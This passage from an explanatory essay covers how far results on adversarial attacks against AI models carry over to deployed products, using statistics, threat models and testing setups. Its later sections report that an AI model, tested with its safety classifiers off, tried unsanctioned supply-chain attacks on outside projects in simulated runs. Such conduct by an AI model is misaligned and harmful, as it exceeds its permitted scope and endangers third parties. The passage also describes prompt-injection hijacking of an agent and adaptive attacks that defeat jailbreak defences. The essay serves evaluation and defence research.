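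Part of the difference is purely arithmetical. Suppose a list contains three attacks, and each gets a chatbot to answer 30 of 100 harmful requests. The average success rate is 30 per cent. If each attack works on different requests, someone who uses the right one for each request succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Let I(a, x) be 1 if attack a succeeds on input x and 0 if it fails. Then for any set of attacks:

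average over a and x of I(a, x) ≤ average over x of [maximum over a of I(a, x)]

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the right-hand side to measure vulnerability to an attacker who chooses the best strategy for every input. For a fixed list of attacks, researchers can calculate it by counting an input as vulnerable if any attack succeeds, much as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends for images. This assumes the attacker can try all three attacks and see which one worked. The 90 per cent still understates vulnerability to an attacker who can study the defence and invent a fourth attack.

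Even researchers who try to test adaptively often do it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 defences from leading conferences, although the developers had tried adaptive tests of their own. In one case, the developers' adaptive attack did about as well as one that ignored the defence. Tramer and colleagues treat this as a warning sign, since knowing about a defence should almost always help an attacker. They regard a test against an attacker unaware of the defence as only a sanity check.

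The same problem has reappeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but under adaptive attack the rate exceeded 90 per cent for most of the 12. Simon Willison notes in *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025) that the 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes defeated all 12.

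At least one contest participant beat each defence, but that doesn't show how likely any one person would be to do so. A product might also limit attempts, close suspicious accounts or combine several defences. The adaptive rates therefore apply most directly to attackers with time and many tries. For those attackers, the original near-zero rates were far too low. Those rates also can't be used to rank the defences. If attacks from an old list succeed 1 and 3 per cent of the time against two defences, and adaptive attacks succeed more than 90 per cent of the time against both, the two-point difference probably reflects which attacks were on the list.

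### Do real attackers use these methods?

Some researchers doubt that criminals attack AI systems in the ways that papers describe. Apruzzese and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's team worked with people in industry and could not identify any real attacker who used gradients to craft an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't see the detectors' parameters, and companies don't design the detectors to answer outsiders' queries. The features also constrain one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely. On this view, the most practical attack is to alter the traffic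 blindly and hope that it gets through.

Weaknesses found with gradients may still matter despite the lack of gradient attacks in practice, because attackers may find them in other ways. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that an attacker might not use gradients and suggests that one could instead try random changes and keep whichever works best. TextFooler, which fooled BERT on most film reviews, needs only the model's confidence scores. A white-box test can therefore reveal a real weakness but give a poor estimate of how often anyone will exploit it.

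*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023) makes the broader claim that such attacks have not significantly threatened complex systems outside the laboratory. This could mean that the attacks cannot work on products, or that criminals rarely use them. The later tests on commercial cars and chatbots weaken the first reading, but they are not evidence for or against the second, because researchers carried them out.

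Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, ask whether defending the model is worth the cost. They compare an ordinary model with one trained to resist attacks, which is usually less accurate. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost through robust training. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model is wrong equally often on all inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models cost the same when:

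(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z

This simplifies to z = pA. With A = 95 per cent and p = 1 per cent, the robust model is worthwhile only if its accuracy is at least 94.05 per cent. Robust training can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, so Raff and colleagues advise most companies against it. They recommend changing the surrounding system instead, where that can reduce the risk.

They acknowledge that a successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary error. Someone who repays a mistaken loan costs the bank little, while a fraudster may move the money out of reach. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy becomes z = kpA / (1 − p + kp). With A = 95 per cent:

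| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack (ordinary error = 1) | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.95 points |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 8.7 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.94 points |

The advice therefore depends on p and k, and companies rarely know either. An absence of known incidents is weak evidence about p. Suppose 100 attacks succeed, and each has a one in ten chance of being noticed and, if noticed, a one in ten chance of being publicly reported. The chance that no report appears is still 37 per cent.

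A lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence that they are rare when the attacks are easy to notice. People would probably notice if false signs regularly made cars brake on motorways, but a backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger, and poisoning that lowers a model's accuracy by two points may look like an ordinary shortcoming. Grosse and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to notice an attack, but the answers were too uninformative to analyse. They also suggest that incidents may be few partly because few systems give outsiders the access that attacks need, which supports those who doubt the threat. Even so, the probability of an attack can rise quickly if it becomes profitable or if companies block the easier methods that criminals use now.

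### Threat models that can be checked against a product

A threat model is most useful if someone who knows the product can say whether each part of it is true. "A black-box attacker with limited queries" could describe almost anyone. For the film website, a more precise version might be:

| Element | Statement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Lower one film's score by half a star for a week | Look at how the site calculates scores |
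| Knowledge | Knows that the site corrects spelling, and sees whether a review counted as favourable but not the model's confidence | Inspect what the site publishes and returns to users |
| Capabilities | Can post and edit reviews from their own accounts only | Test the permissions of an ordinary account |
| Budget | 20 accounts, three posts or edits a day each, for seven days | Check the posting limits and how easily one person can open 20 accounts |
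| Adaptation | Can change the wording after each result | Check how soon the result appears |

This attacker can make 420 queries. TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries for a one-sentence review and 1,134 for a full-length one. Even if the site showed the confidence scores that TextFooler uses, the attacker could alter only two or three short reviews, and usually not even one long one. The published success rate therefore does not apply to this attacker, who would have to find a method that needs fewer queries or prepare the reviews on a surrogate model.

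Writing the elements separately also shows which combinations make no sense. Shejwalkar and colleagues listed eight possible attackers by whether they alter data or updates, whether they can see the model, and whether they act once or repeatedly, but kept only two. An attacker who cannot see the model, for example, has no information to use in adapting poisoned data from round to round, and one who has broken into a phone would rewrite the phone's update rather than just its data.

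When an attacker's skill is hard to estimate, a threat model can describe what the product would let a successful attacker do. In October 2025, Meta published a rule that takes this approach for AI agents, models that can use tools. Under the rule, an agent without human supervision should have at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Someone can check all three from the agent's permissions without knowing how often prompt injection succeeds. The rule limits the harm from an attack but does not make the model harder to fool.

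Some facts in a threat model are settings that a company can easily change. For this reason, Grosse and colleagues warn against basing a security assessment on query limits. If the film website raised its limit from three posts a day to 30, the same attacker would have 4,200 attempts in a week, enough to run TextFooler on about 25 short reviews.

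## Estimating and stating how far a result carries

Suppose the researchers in the opening example altered 1,000 film reviews and fooled BERT with 800 of them. The success rate is 80 per cent, and the usual formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 77.5 to 82.5 per cent. This interval accounts only for random variation in which reviews they drew from the collection. It would be just as narrow if the same attack fooled the film website's classifier only 5 per cent of the time. To extend the estimate to other models, datasets or conditions, researchers have to test several of them and measure how much the results vary.

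### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST report AI 800-3, February 2026) separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed questions in a test set, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

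The same average score can estimate both, but with different uncertainty. Suppose a benchmark has n questions, researchers ask each one m times, and the model has its own probability θ of answering each question correctly. Let W be the average of θ(1 − θ), which measures inconsistency on the same question, and let B be the variance of θ between questions. Then:

Variance of the estimate of benchmark accuracy = W/(nm)

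Variance of the estimate of generalized accuracy = W/(nm) + B/n

Two invented models that both score 50 per cent on 100 questions show the difference:

| Model | Tries per question | Margin, benchmark accuracy | Margin, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on half the questions, always wrong on the rest | 1 | 0 | ±10 points |
| The same | 25 | 0 | ±10 points |
| Right half the time on every question | 1 | ±10 points | ±10 points |
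| The same | 25 | ±2 points | ±2 points |

Repeating the questions reduces only the uncertainty that comes from inconsistency. For the first model, researchers would need new questions.

Keller and colleagues analysed 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, which contains science questions, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. They gave similar accuracy figures but intervals of different widths:

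| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average, ignoring repeated tries | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Average that uses the repeated tries | Valid | Narrower |
| Mixed-effects model | | Narrowest |

Intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than valid intervals for benchmark accuracy because they also include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the broader population of questions.

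A mixed-effects model estimates the difficulty of the questions together with the ability of the models. In a simple version:

logit(p) = a + b, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, a is the language model's ability and b is the question's easiness. Probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 per cent have logits of −2.2, 0 and 2.2. The ability a is a fixed effect, with a separate value for each named model. The easiness b is a random effect, so the analysis treats the questions as draws from a population and estimates how widely that population varies. The result can therefore extend to new questions, provided they come from the same population.

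The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, which researchers can partly check against the data. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found that a mixed-effects analysis of six language models can change which rankings are believable, but only if researchers specify the random effects correctly, which the study's first attempt failed to do.

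The analysis can also show whether more tries or more questions would help. A group of models averaged about 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Their answers to the same question varied more on the task about the validity of arguments, so more tries would help most there. Their results varied more from question to question on the task about small data tables, where more questions would help most.

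Results from a small set of questions can be very uncertain. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) estimated how often models would succeed over repeated attempts at 30 mathematics problems. With five attempts per problem, their 95 per cent intervals were 25 to 30 points wide.

### Extending the approach to attacks

Keller and colleagues analysed correct answers, not attacks, and their generalized accuracy concerns new questions for the same models. An extension to attacks needs separate terms for whatever might differ in the product:

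logit(probability of success) = β + u + v + w

β is the overall level, u is the effect of the model, v is the effect of the dataset and w is the effect of the item, such as one review. Each of the last three is a random effect with its own variance. If researchers want to predict an attack on another review from the same collection against BERT, only w is new. For the film website, u and v are new as well, so the prediction has to include the variation between models and between datasets. A complete version would also have terms for the surrounding system and the attacker.

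Some attack studies already fit part of this model. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) included random effects for prompts and participants, and estimated a variance of 3.67 between prompts, which is a standard deviation of 1.92 logits. An attack that succeeds half the time on a typical prompt would then succeed 87 per cent of the time on a prompt one standard deviation easier and 13 per cent of the time on a prompt one standard deviation harder. A success rate measured on a few prompts could therefore be far from the rate on others. The study treated its language models as fixed effects, so this analysis does not estimate how much untested models would vary.

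The fixed-effect fallacy is generalising from a few tested cases as if they were the whole population. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) takes the idea from Clark, who in 1973 criticised language researchers for testing a few nouns and verbs and drawing conclusions about all of them. Security researchers can make the same mistake by testing a few models and drawing conclusions about all models, even when they sample hundreds of reviews correctly.

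Simply adding the effects also assumes that a change affects every model alike. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models with different software around them. One arrangement split each task among several calls to the model and combined the answers. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on questions that test whether a model merely agrees with the user. A single term for the surrounding system would average these opposite effects to almost zero.

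Researchers can add an interaction term for each pair of elements, as *DEPART* (2026) did for models, benchmarks and languages. *DEPART* left out a term for all three together because it had one result per combination, so the analysis could not separate that term from random noise. An attack study that runs each combination of model, dataset and surrounding system once would have the same problem.

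### Why one stand-in is not enough

A study of BERT alone can estimate only the sum β + u. An 80 per cent success rate gives a sum of about 1.4 on the logit scale. BERT may be typical, with β at 1.4 and u at 0, or the attack may succeed on the average model only 20 per cent of the time, with β at −1.4 and BERT's u at 2.8. The results fit both equally well, and testing BERT on more reviews would not help to choose between them.

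Adding a second model makes an estimate possible, but a very poor one. If the effects of models follow a normal distribution and researchers measure each model's rate precisely, the true standard deviation between models could plausibly be this many times the estimate:

| Models tested | Lowest plausible multiple | Highest plausible multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
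| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) treated six language models as a sample from a larger population and reported that its estimate of the variance between them was substantially imprecise.

### Predicting the rate on a sixth model

Suppose an attack succeeds on five models at rates of 90, 80, 60, 30 and 10 per cent, with enough test items per model to ignore sampling error. The mean is 54 per cent, but only one of the five rates is within 20 points of it, so the rate on a sixth model could also be far from the mean.

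A confidence interval shows how well the researchers know the mean over all such models, while a prediction interval shows where the result for a single new model is likely to fall. Medical researchers use prediction intervals to estimate a treatment's effect in a new trial. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* explains that when true effects differ widely between trials, the mean and its confidence interval do not show that spread.

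*When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual formula:

Prediction interval = mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

τ is the standard deviation between models, SE is the standard error of the mean, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of models. For five models and a 95 per cent interval, t is 3.18. Applied directly to the percentages, the formula gives an impossible range of −63 to 171 per cent. Converting the rates to logits first avoids this. The mean is then 0.19, τ is 1.75 and SE is 0.78, so the interval runs from −5.92 to 6.30. Converted back, that is 0.3 to 99.8 per cent.

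| Rates on five models | Mean | 95% prediction interval for a sixth |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80%, 60%, 30%, 10% | 54% | 0.3–99.8% |
| 58%, 56%, 54%, 52%, 50% | 54% | 43–65% |

Both sets of rates have the same mean, but that mean is a useful prediction of the rate on a sixth model only for the second set. The researchers have learned almost nothing about the sixth model's rate from the first set.

The formula assumes that the models' logits follow a normal distribution, and five models are too few to check this. A cruder method avoids the assumption. If the sixth model is a random draw from the same population, it is equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking, so it has a one in three chance of scoring outside the range of the other five. Researchers would need to test 39 models for the range of scores to include a new model's score 95 per cent of the time.

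Sometimes it is better not to report an average. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a review of medical studies of breathlessness, did not pool results when the prediction interval was wider than 10 per cent. Under that rule, neither mean in the table would appear. Security researchers could instead report the rate for each model.

### Two successes in 30, or one car in four

The tests of traffic-sign attacks on commercial vehicles give different intervals depending on what one counts. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* reports three runs for each combination of attack, surrogate, sign and car. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car. Exact 95 per cent intervals for a proportion are:

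| Unit | Successes | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 6 of 90 | 6.7% | 2.5–13.9% |
| Combination | 2 of 30 | 6.7% | 0.8–22.1% |
| Car | 1 of 4 | 25% | 0.6–80.6% |

The first two intervals are too narrow for a claim about new cars, because they were calculated as if tests on the same car were independent. A fifth car would have its own detector and software, which would affect every attack on it. The number of cars therefore limits what the study can show about other cars. Testing 100 more patches on the same four cars would have narrowed the interval for combinations without removing that limit.

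The 6.7 per cent rate is the chance that a combination picked at random from those tested succeeds. The 25 per cent rate is the share of cars on which at least one attack worked, which is closer to the risk from an attacker who can try several patches. That share depends on how many attacks the researchers tried, since each one is another chance to succeed. They also ran twice as many tests on the vulnerable car as on each of the others, because it was the only one that recognised both kinds of sign.

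The researchers borrowed or rented recent car models from popular brands, but even the widest interval is calculated as if they had drawn the cars at random. Only two of the cars recognised stop signs, so for those signs the result is one car in two, with an interval of 1.3 to 98.7 per cent. For speed-limit signs, the result is none in three, with an interval of 0 to 70.8 per cent.

The researchers estimate that their setup can represent at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They calculated this from the total sales of five brands, although they tested one model from each of four. The estimate holds only if all of a brand's models have recognition systems with the same weaknesses. A brand's sales show how many people a fault might affect, but not whether its other models share it.

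Transfer rates on academic models did not predict which attacks would succeed on the cars. In the original papers, FTE transferred 89.8 per cent of the time, SIB 46.1 per cent and RP2 18.9 per cent. FTE failed on all four cars, while SIB and RP2 each accounted for one of the two successes.

### Reweighting results for a different setting

If a study's conditions are the same as the product's but occur in different proportions, researchers can correct the overall rate without new tests. Suppose a patch on a stop sign succeeds in 70 per cent of daytime tests and 20 per cent of night-time tests. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by how often each condition occurs:

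| Daytime share | Calculation | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 | 60% |
| 30% | 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 20 | 35% |

If an attack succeeds 70 per cent of the time by day and 20 per cent by night, a study with 80 per cent daytime pictures would report a 60 per cent success rate. For a setting where 30 per cent of attacks happen by day, the corrected rate is 35 per cent. The correction must weight the two rates by when attacks occur, which may differ from when people drive. An attacker who can choose the time would attack by day and succeed 70 per cent of the time.

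The correction is valid only if the success rate within each group is the same in the new setting. "Daytime" may be too broad a group. The fluorescent-ink attack weakened sharply as the light grew brighter, so its daytime rate would differ between a dull winter and a bright summer. Researchers could divide the tests more finely by brightness, but each group would then contain fewer tests. A different camera or detector could also change the rate in every group, and no set of weights would correct for that.

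The researchers must also have sampled every group that occurs in the new setting. The vehicle tests took place on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm, so they contain no night-time results to reweight. If the study in the example had no night-time tests either, the overall rate in the second setting could be anywhere from 21 per cent (if the attack never works at night) to 91 per cent (if it always does).

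A small group can make the corrected rate imprecise. If the study ran 160 tests in daytime and 40 at night, the original 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about 6 points. The corrected 35 per cent would have a margin of about 9, because the correction gives most of the weight to the 40 night-time tests.

### Choosing stand-ins

A prediction interval is meaningful only if the tested models resemble a sample from the population that contains the product. Many easily downloaded models are closely related. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard and found that many were fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Counting these as independent models makes results look more precise than they are.

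Suppose researchers test 20 models, five from each of four families, and 80 per cent of the variance in the models' logits lies between families. These models would estimate the average about as precisely as 4.8 unrelated models (20/(1 + 4 × 0.8)). Testing 20 fine-tuned versions of BERT would show how much fine-tuning matters, but not how other families behave.

Researchers therefore need several families first, and then different sizes and kinds of training within each. For the film website, they could fine-tune a small and a large version of BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and Qwen2.5 to classify reviews, then train a second copy of each model on attacked reviews. This gives 16 models in which size and training vary separately. If the only large model were also the only one trained to resist attacks, the researchers could not tell whether its size or its training made it more robust.

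In Hardy and colleagues' data, model size was linked to about 40 per cent of the variance in ability on ordinary benchmarks. The submitter's identity explained about 9 per cent, more than the model's architecture did, perhaps because contributors train and document their models differently. Attack success may depend on other traits.

Similarity to the product also matters when testing whether attacks transfer. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends at least three surrogates, including one that closely resembles the product's model and one that does not. It measures resemblance by comparing how two networks represent the same inputs. A company can make this comparison with its own model, but outsiders usually can't because they don't have access to the product's inner layers.

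Robustness to attack is a poor basis for choosing a surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended image classifiers by robustness and tested how well nine attacks transferred from models at different points in the ranking. Correlations between a surrogate's robustness and attack transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, with no consistent direction.

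### Checking a prediction on a commercial system

Before paying for tests on a commercial system, researchers can test their prediction method on open models by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its rate from the others. With the rates of 90, 80, 60, 30 and 10 per cent, predicting each from the mean of the other four gives an average error of 34 percentage points. A method this inaccurate on open models is unlikely to do better on a commercial system.

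Closely related models have to be held out together. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) did this in one test of its predictions of how often fine-tuned language models would behave in a certain way outside the subject area of their training. A score of 1 was perfect, and 0 was no better than using the held-out group's own mean. When one model was held out at a time, the median score for unsafe responses was 0.67, but 7 of 50 scores were below zero, so a relationship that fits most models well can still be useless for the next one.

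The final check uses a commercial system that played no part in designing the attack or choosing the stand-ins. With the owner's permission, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the attack, the items, the number of tries and the definition of success.
2. Publish or deposit the prediction interval before testing.
3. Run the test and record the date and the product's version.
4. Report the result whether or not it falls inside the interval.

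If the predicted interval is 43 to 65 per cent and the product's rate is 15 per cent, the researchers have good evidence that the stand-ins do not represent the product. About 100 independent attempts would be enough to detect this gap, since they measure a rate to within 10 points. If the product's rate is 55 per cent, the prediction has passed one test, but a poor method could also have been right by luck. An interval of 0.3 to 99.8 per cent would pass almost any test, so passing would be little evidence that the method works. Researchers also cannot learn how much commercial systems vary by testing only one, just as they cannot learn how much open models vary by testing only BERT.

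A few results from the product may improve the prediction. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) predicted models' full benchmark scores from a tenth of the questions, using other models' results to fit the relationship. The typical error for held-out model families was 1.9 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method. However, those were ordinary benchmarks, and the fitted relationship might not hold for a product with a filter that blocks one kind of attack.

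### Rewriting an overbroad conclusion

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims. "The attack fooled BERT on 800 of 1,000 reviews" is descriptive. "It would fool similar classifiers" is inferential, because it extends to models that nobody tested. "These classifiers are unsafe" is evaluative and also depends on what counts as harm. Researchers often go from a descriptive claim to an evaluative one without evidence for the inferential claim that connects them.

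Suppose the paper in the opening example ends: "Our attacks defeat BERT and YOLOv7, which shows that deployed AI systems are vulnerable." With invented figures, a version that the experiments support would be:

> An attacker with full access to a BERT model fine-tuned on public film reviews changed the model's label on 800 of 1,000 favourable reviews by replacing a few words. An attacker with full access to YOLOv7 made it miss the stop sign in 450 of 500 public street photographs by adding a digital patch. We tested one text classifier and one object detector, so we cannot estimate how much these rates vary between models. We did not test commercial products, attackers without access to the model, spelling correction, posting limits, printed patches, night-time scenes or driving software. We also did not ask readers whether the altered reviews were still favourable.

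This version states the models, the data and the attacker, and lists the conditions the researchers did not test. It still supports the weakest of the three claims from the start, that such a vulnerability can exist. A company that uses BERT can see that the result may apply to its product and that it should repeat the test with its own spelling corrector. The last sentence of this version matters because word swaps can change a review's meaning.

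Researchers can draw a stronger conclusion if they have evidence about variation. After the tests on five models, they could write, "The success rate ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, so we cannot usefully predict the rate on a sixth model," and for the vehicle study, "At least one attack worked on one of the four cars we tested."

Negative findings need the same care. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) studied whether chatbots that search the web would use pages controlled by an attacker. For the chatbots in the study, it ruled out that the choice of chatbot changed the odds of success by more than a factor of two. It concluded that large effects are unlikely but smaller ones remain possible, so it would have been wrong to say that the choice of model makes no difference. A factor of two is still considerable, since it could raise a success rate from 50 to 67 per cent.

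A claim should also state how many runs it rests on. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should not present a single run as proof of reliable performance, because results vary between runs. The same applies to an attack tried only once.

Many papers keep a broad conclusion and add a paragraph near the end stating that the results may not generalise to other models or datasets. If the abstract states that deployed AI is vulnerable and the limitations paragraph states that the results may hold only for BERT and YOLOv7, the paper contradicts itself, and readers who see only the abstract will repeat the broader claim. The general caveat also applies to almost every study, so it does not help a company decide whether the result applies to its product. A specific limit such as "We tested only in daylight" is more useful, because a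 carmaker would then know to run the attack at night. That limit belongs in the same sentence as the success rate.

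## Testing closer to the production system

Researchers who know which conditions their study left out can often test some of them in a setup closer to the production system. The options below are ordered roughly from least to most realistic.

| Setting | What it shares with the product | Access needed | Main cost | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt pipeline around an open model | The known filters, limits and other software | A description of the product | Engineering time | The company's own model and anything it keeps secret |
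| Hardware rig or simulator | A real component, or the surroundings that the builders include | The component, or enough detail to imitate it | Months of building | Whatever the builders leave out, such as staff who respond to attacks |
| Commercial interface | The company's model, in some version | An account | Fees and slow data collection | Instructions, filters and settings that users get by another route |
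| Private copy of the deployed system | The model and software on the day of copying | The company's agreement | Staff time on both sides | Live data, real users and later updates |
| Monitored field test | Nearly everything, including people | Consent from the company and the people affected | Supervision, small samples and possible harm | Rare failures and attacks too dangerous to try |

Researchers can use an inexpensive setting to find promising attacks and then check them in a realistic one, as Morgulis and colleagues did with altered speed-limit signs.

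### Rebuilt pipelines, rigs and simulators

Researchers could rebuild the film website's pipeline by putting their fine-tuned BERT behind a spelling corrector and limiting each account to three posts a day. They could then measure how far an attack moves a film's score, and remove one part at a time to see which one stops the attack. The site would probably not let them remove parts of its live system. However, the rebuilt corrector is only a stand-in for the site's own. Researchers can compare the two on ordinary misspelt reviews, but correctors that agree on those may still treat reviews altered for an attack differently.

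On a hardware rig, testers connect a real component, such as a car's sign-recognition unit, to a computer that plays it video and records its output. They can simulate the same drive toward a stop sign hundreds of times, at speeds that would be dangerous on a road. The test includes the unit's own model and its memory for signs. But if the computer feeds video directly into the unit, the test leaves out the camera, so it can't measure how glare, dirt and focus affect the image of a printed patch.

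A simulator replaces the tested system's surroundings with software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulator called Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It imitates a fictional research company's network as a stand-in for real ones, and the AI system under test attacks it. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so most of the expense was in building the network.

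Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95 per cent interval of about 74 to 100 per cent for the success rate in further runs on the same network, but they cover only one network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways Zero Energy was easier than a real network. It had no security staff, AISI had turned off a Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation, and a router error let the models reach internal services sooner than planned. It may have been harder in other ways, because it had no old, neglected systems and no employees to deceive. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks. He also warns that the result does not prove that AI can reliably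 break into any well-defended organisation. Because these differences could push the success rate up or down, simply lowering it would not give a reliable estimate for real networks.

The result is more useful as evidence of ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that success on a task sets a lower bound on what a system can do, though it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another.

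### Testing through the commercial interface

Suppose a shop builds a refund chatbot on a commercial language model, and a tester sends attacks to the same model through its API. The test uses the right model but leaves out the shop's instructions, its filter and its rule that staff approve large refunds. The model's developer may also offer it in several forms, with different hidden instructions, moderation and search settings.

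In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.3 Instant through OpenAI's API and on the ChatGPT website, with web search on and off. They used 198 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge. They asked each question three times in each of the four conditions, collecting 4,812 answers within one week.

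| Benchmark | Web search | Correct, API | Correct, website |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ | On | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On SafetyBench, the API did better than the website without search, but the website did better when both used search. On BBQ, the difference between them was not statistically significant with or without search. Encarnación and colleagues write that, without search, the website was roughly half as likely as the API to answer a SafetyBench question correctly. That misreads an odds ratio of 0.53, since the share of correct answers differed by only 2.6 percentage points.

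Some disagreement between the two interfaces is random. Without search, two API answers to the same SafetyBench question disagreed 4.3 per cent of the time, two website answers 8.2 per cent, and an API answer and a website answer 10.3 per cent. A tester who ran each question once on each interface would have mistaken much of this randomness for an effect of the interface.

The sources differed far more than the answers. For a typical question, only about 4 per cent of the cited web pages appeared in both the API's answer and the text of the website's answer. This could matter for indirect prompt injection, because a test through the API will miss an attack if the API never retrieves the doctored page that the website would have retrieved.

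The study included no attacks, so it can't show how much an attack success rate would change between the interfaces. It also recorded only six refusals, all on BBQ without search, too few to compare refusals between the interfaces. Encarnación and colleagues tested the website without logging in, so a subscriber with saved preferences might get different answers. They add that companies update deployed systems between numbered releases without announcing it. Someone who repeats the test a month later under the same product name may therefore be testing a different system.

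Interface tests need no permission beyond an account, but large API studies are expensive because of fees. Collecting answers from the website for even one week required automated browser sessions, delays between requests and continual maintenance.

### Private access before and after release

A company can give testers a private copy of its system, or early access along with an explanation of how the parts fit together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such an arrangement with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's team had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. The team found two software vulnerabilities but at first thought other protections would prevent attackers from exploiting them. It then combined the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacks the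 agent through the content it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites.

A test of the language model alone could not have found the software flaws, and a conventional software test might have stopped when the flaws were first judged harmless. The company decides whether to grant this kind of access and what the copy contains. The copy may lack the live product's accounts, stored data and traffic, or run without some of the safeguards that customers get.

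### What a test with safeguards off measures

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with the cyber classifiers turned off. OpenAI uses these filters to block dangerous hacking activity. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model would attack outsiders while trying to solve a difficult security exercise. A supply-chain attack involves tampering with software that the victim gets from someone else.

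The researchers used a language model to write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. Internet access seemed to be on, but another language model invented every network reply, so no real system was involved. Astra reached the final stage, trying to deliver malicious code to an outside project, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5, which was tested on fewer scenarios, never did. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives these figures to one decimal place and describes the runs that reached this stage as completed attacks, but the count in the institute's own report includes attempts that the project's simulated maintainer blocked.

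This configuration answers the question of what the model tends to do in such situations if no filter intervenes. The rate for the released product depends on two further numbers:

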